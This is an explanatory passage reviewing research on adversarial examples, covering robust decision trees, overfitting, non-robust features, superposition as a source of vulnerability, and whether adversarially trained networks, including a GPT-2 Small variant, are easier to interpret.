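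Later methods give the user more control over the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Vos and Verwer (2020) presented GROOT, an algorithm that also scores tests by their worst-case Gini impurity, in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that only some of a model's inputs may come from attackers, so GROOT has a setting that balances accuracy for ordinary users against robustness to attackers. In the spam example, the safer threshold is better only if attackers send more than half of the messages. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) treats GROOT and TREANT, a more flexible but slower algorithm, as the best of the methods that choose one test at a time.

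### Is vulnerability in networks a form of overfitting?

There is some evidence that memorisation makes neural networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Arpit and colleagues found that fitting random labels made networks easier to fool with tiny changes to an image. Fitting a wrong label moves the decision boundary closer to correctly labelled examples.

Even benign overfitting may help an attacker. Wyner and colleagues described how a random forest's overfitting to mislabelled examples affects its predictions only in small areas around them. New inputs rarely land in these areas by chance, but an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that do.

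The usual defence for neural networks is adversarial training, which creates attacks during training and teaches the network to give the right answer anyway. This can also overfit, so that the network resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) examines this problem.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) summarises an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that counts against overfitting as the general explanation for adversarial vulnerability. The training images contained faint changes designed to make a network give a particular wrong label, and each image was paired with that label. For example, a photograph of a dog might contain changes that make a network call it a cat, and be labelled "cat". These labels look plainly wrong to a person,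 but a network trained on the images still learned to classify unaltered ones.

The faint changes must therefore have contained patterns that real photographs of cats also contain. If they had only reflected quirks of one network's training images, they would not have helped a network recognise new cats. Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the right label on ordinary images but a small alteration can disrupt them. A network that relies on them isn't overfitting, since they also predict the labels of new images.

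Non-robust features could also make a network opaque without any memorisation. A feature can be general and useful but correspond to nothing a person notices in the image. Someone looking for familiar concepts might mistake it for noise.

The experiment doesn't show that every attack relies on useful patterns. Some attacks might exploit flaws in how a network stores information, even if the training data contain nothing misleading.

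### Attacks through overlapping features

Superposition is one such flaw. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attack as superposition formed. These networks can't have overfitted, because they had unlimited training data. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

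The explanation depends on how a network reads one feature when others overlap with it. If feature *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and points along the arrow *v*ᵢ, the reading for feature *j* is

$$\text{reading}_j=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small, but an attacker can choose changes whose interference adds up.

Suppose a network has to identify which of five classes has the most evidence, and it represents the classes in two neurons, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. An input contains 0.6 units of evidence for class A and 0.4 for class B. An attacker adds 0.2 units for class C.

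| Class | Evidence before | Network's score before | Evidence after | Network's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| C | 0 | −0.36 | 0.2 | −0.16 |
| D | 0 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.75 |
| E | 0 | −0.14 | 0 | −0.30 |

The network switches from A to B, although A still has the most evidence and the attacker didn't change the evidence for either class. C's arrow is next to B's and points mostly away from A's, so evidence for C raises B's score and lowers A's. With five neurons, each class could have its own neuron, and adding evidence for C would affect only C's score.

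Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on a task like this one. They could check that an attack left the right answer unchanged, because the right answer is always the class with the most evidence. They also worked out the best direction of attack from the weights:

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

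Here δ is the change to the input, *W*ₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and *w*ⱼ and *w*ₖ are the vectors the network uses to score the original class and the attacker's target. The researchers compared the attacks this formula predicts with those found by a standard search that didn't use it. Their directions matched closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and a random direction scores about 0).

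A network with as many hidden numbers as classes stored each class separately, and none of 1,000 attempts to fool it succeeded. Adding classes without adding hidden numbers made the network easier to fool.

The theory also explains why an attack designed for one network can work on another. When the inputs were unrelated, networks trained from different random starts ended up with different arrangements of arrows, and only 5% of attacks worked on a second network. When strong correlations between the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks worked.

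These attacks are hard to explain as exploiting non-robust features. When the inputs are unrelated, evidence for C does not help predict whether A or B has more evidence, so the attack exploits how the network stores its evidence rather than a useful pattern in the data.

### From toy tasks to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the change to the image pushed the classifier towards each class, and compared this with the push expected from interference between the classes' arrows. They left out the original and target classes because those would have matched automatically.

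On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Interference therefore shapes attacks most when the layer has far fewer dimensions than there are classes.

However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the CIFAR-10 classifiers were about equally easy to fool whatever the width of the narrow layer, so reducing interference in that layer did not protect them. Attacks may exploit interference in earlier layers or something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every vulnerable network has it.

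They also trained classifiers without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay. This reduced the number of dimensions the networks used from about 29 to 6, and interference predicted the attacks better, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, a common way to reduce overfitting, may therefore make networks more vulnerable to this kind of attack. But the correlation doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed.

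Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they made features rarer to increase superposition, vulnerability generally rose too. The correlation was about 0.99 when they measured vulnerability with the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues had designed. Vulnerability dipped once, where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. In the other direction, adversarial training reduced the networks' superposition.

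Researchers can't adjust superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition there, not the reverse. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They couldn't think of another explanation, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that nobody has tested whether something else could improve the reconstructions.

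They also found that altered images activated more features than ordinary ones. In the network's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by combining many small interferences.

### What adversarial training removes

Non-robust features and superposition may be related. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposed that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap. Elimadi tested this on toy networks with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. With adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested.

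This result is less surprising than it sounds, because Elimadi defined "non-robust" as weak. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, but the settings imply that an attack could change the input by roughly 1. An attack could overwhelm any weak feature, so these features were of little use to the network. Non-robust features in photographs may not be weak in this sense.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. They estimated the number in each layer from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity was spread over its features. Ten features count as ten if they are equally active, but as little more than one if a single feature accounts for nearly all the activity.

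The effect of adversarial training depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. With two classes, it increased the estimated number of features, in some cases doubling it. With ten classes, it could lower the estimate by up to 60%, though wide networks still gained features. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. Adversarial training may add defensive features when a network has spare capacity and otherwise reduce the number of features.

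These estimates, like those of Gorton and Lewis, depend on the quality of the autoencoders. The two groups also measured different things, and neither study shows how much superposition contributes to attacks on large networks.

### Are robust networks easier to read?

Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training made image classifiers much easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis write that the robust networks had neurons that corresponded to concepts people understand, which they attribute to reduced superposition.

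Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training didn't always reduce the number of features, which makes it doubtful that robust networks are readable only because they have fewer. They suggest instead that adversarial training might replace shortcuts that people can't interpret with features closer to human concepts, or that it might improve readability only when networks have to drop features. They didn't measure readability, so they couldn't test either idea.

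*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) extends the question to language models. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, in two ways. Both versions received the same billion tokens in the same order, but one also had to predict text correctly while an attacker altered its embeddings. Afterwards, the two versions were about equally good at completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the café, Tom handed a cup to" with the right name.

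On this task, the robust version activated 1,196 autoencoder features, 26% fewer than the ordinary version's 1,612. Elimadi also looked for the circuit responsible by finding how many of the model's 32,491 internal connections were enough to reproduce its preference for the right name. The other connections received values from a version of the sentence with the names swapped.

| Share of the original preference reproduced | Connections needed, ordinary version | Connections needed, robust version |
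|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A nearly complete explanation needed far fewer connections for the robust version, but a rough one was no simpler. The numbers are approximate because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, each roughly double the last. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other robust versions that passed the same checks, and in a pair trained on different text.

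Both versions trained on the same text, so differences in the data can't explain why one had a smaller circuit. This suggests that the training objective can affect how hard a network is to explain. But the robust version did worse on another task, which involved choosing a later year. The main result also comes from a single simple task in a small, old model. Elimadi didn't measure how much either version had memorised, or test whether people found the smaller circuits easier to understand.
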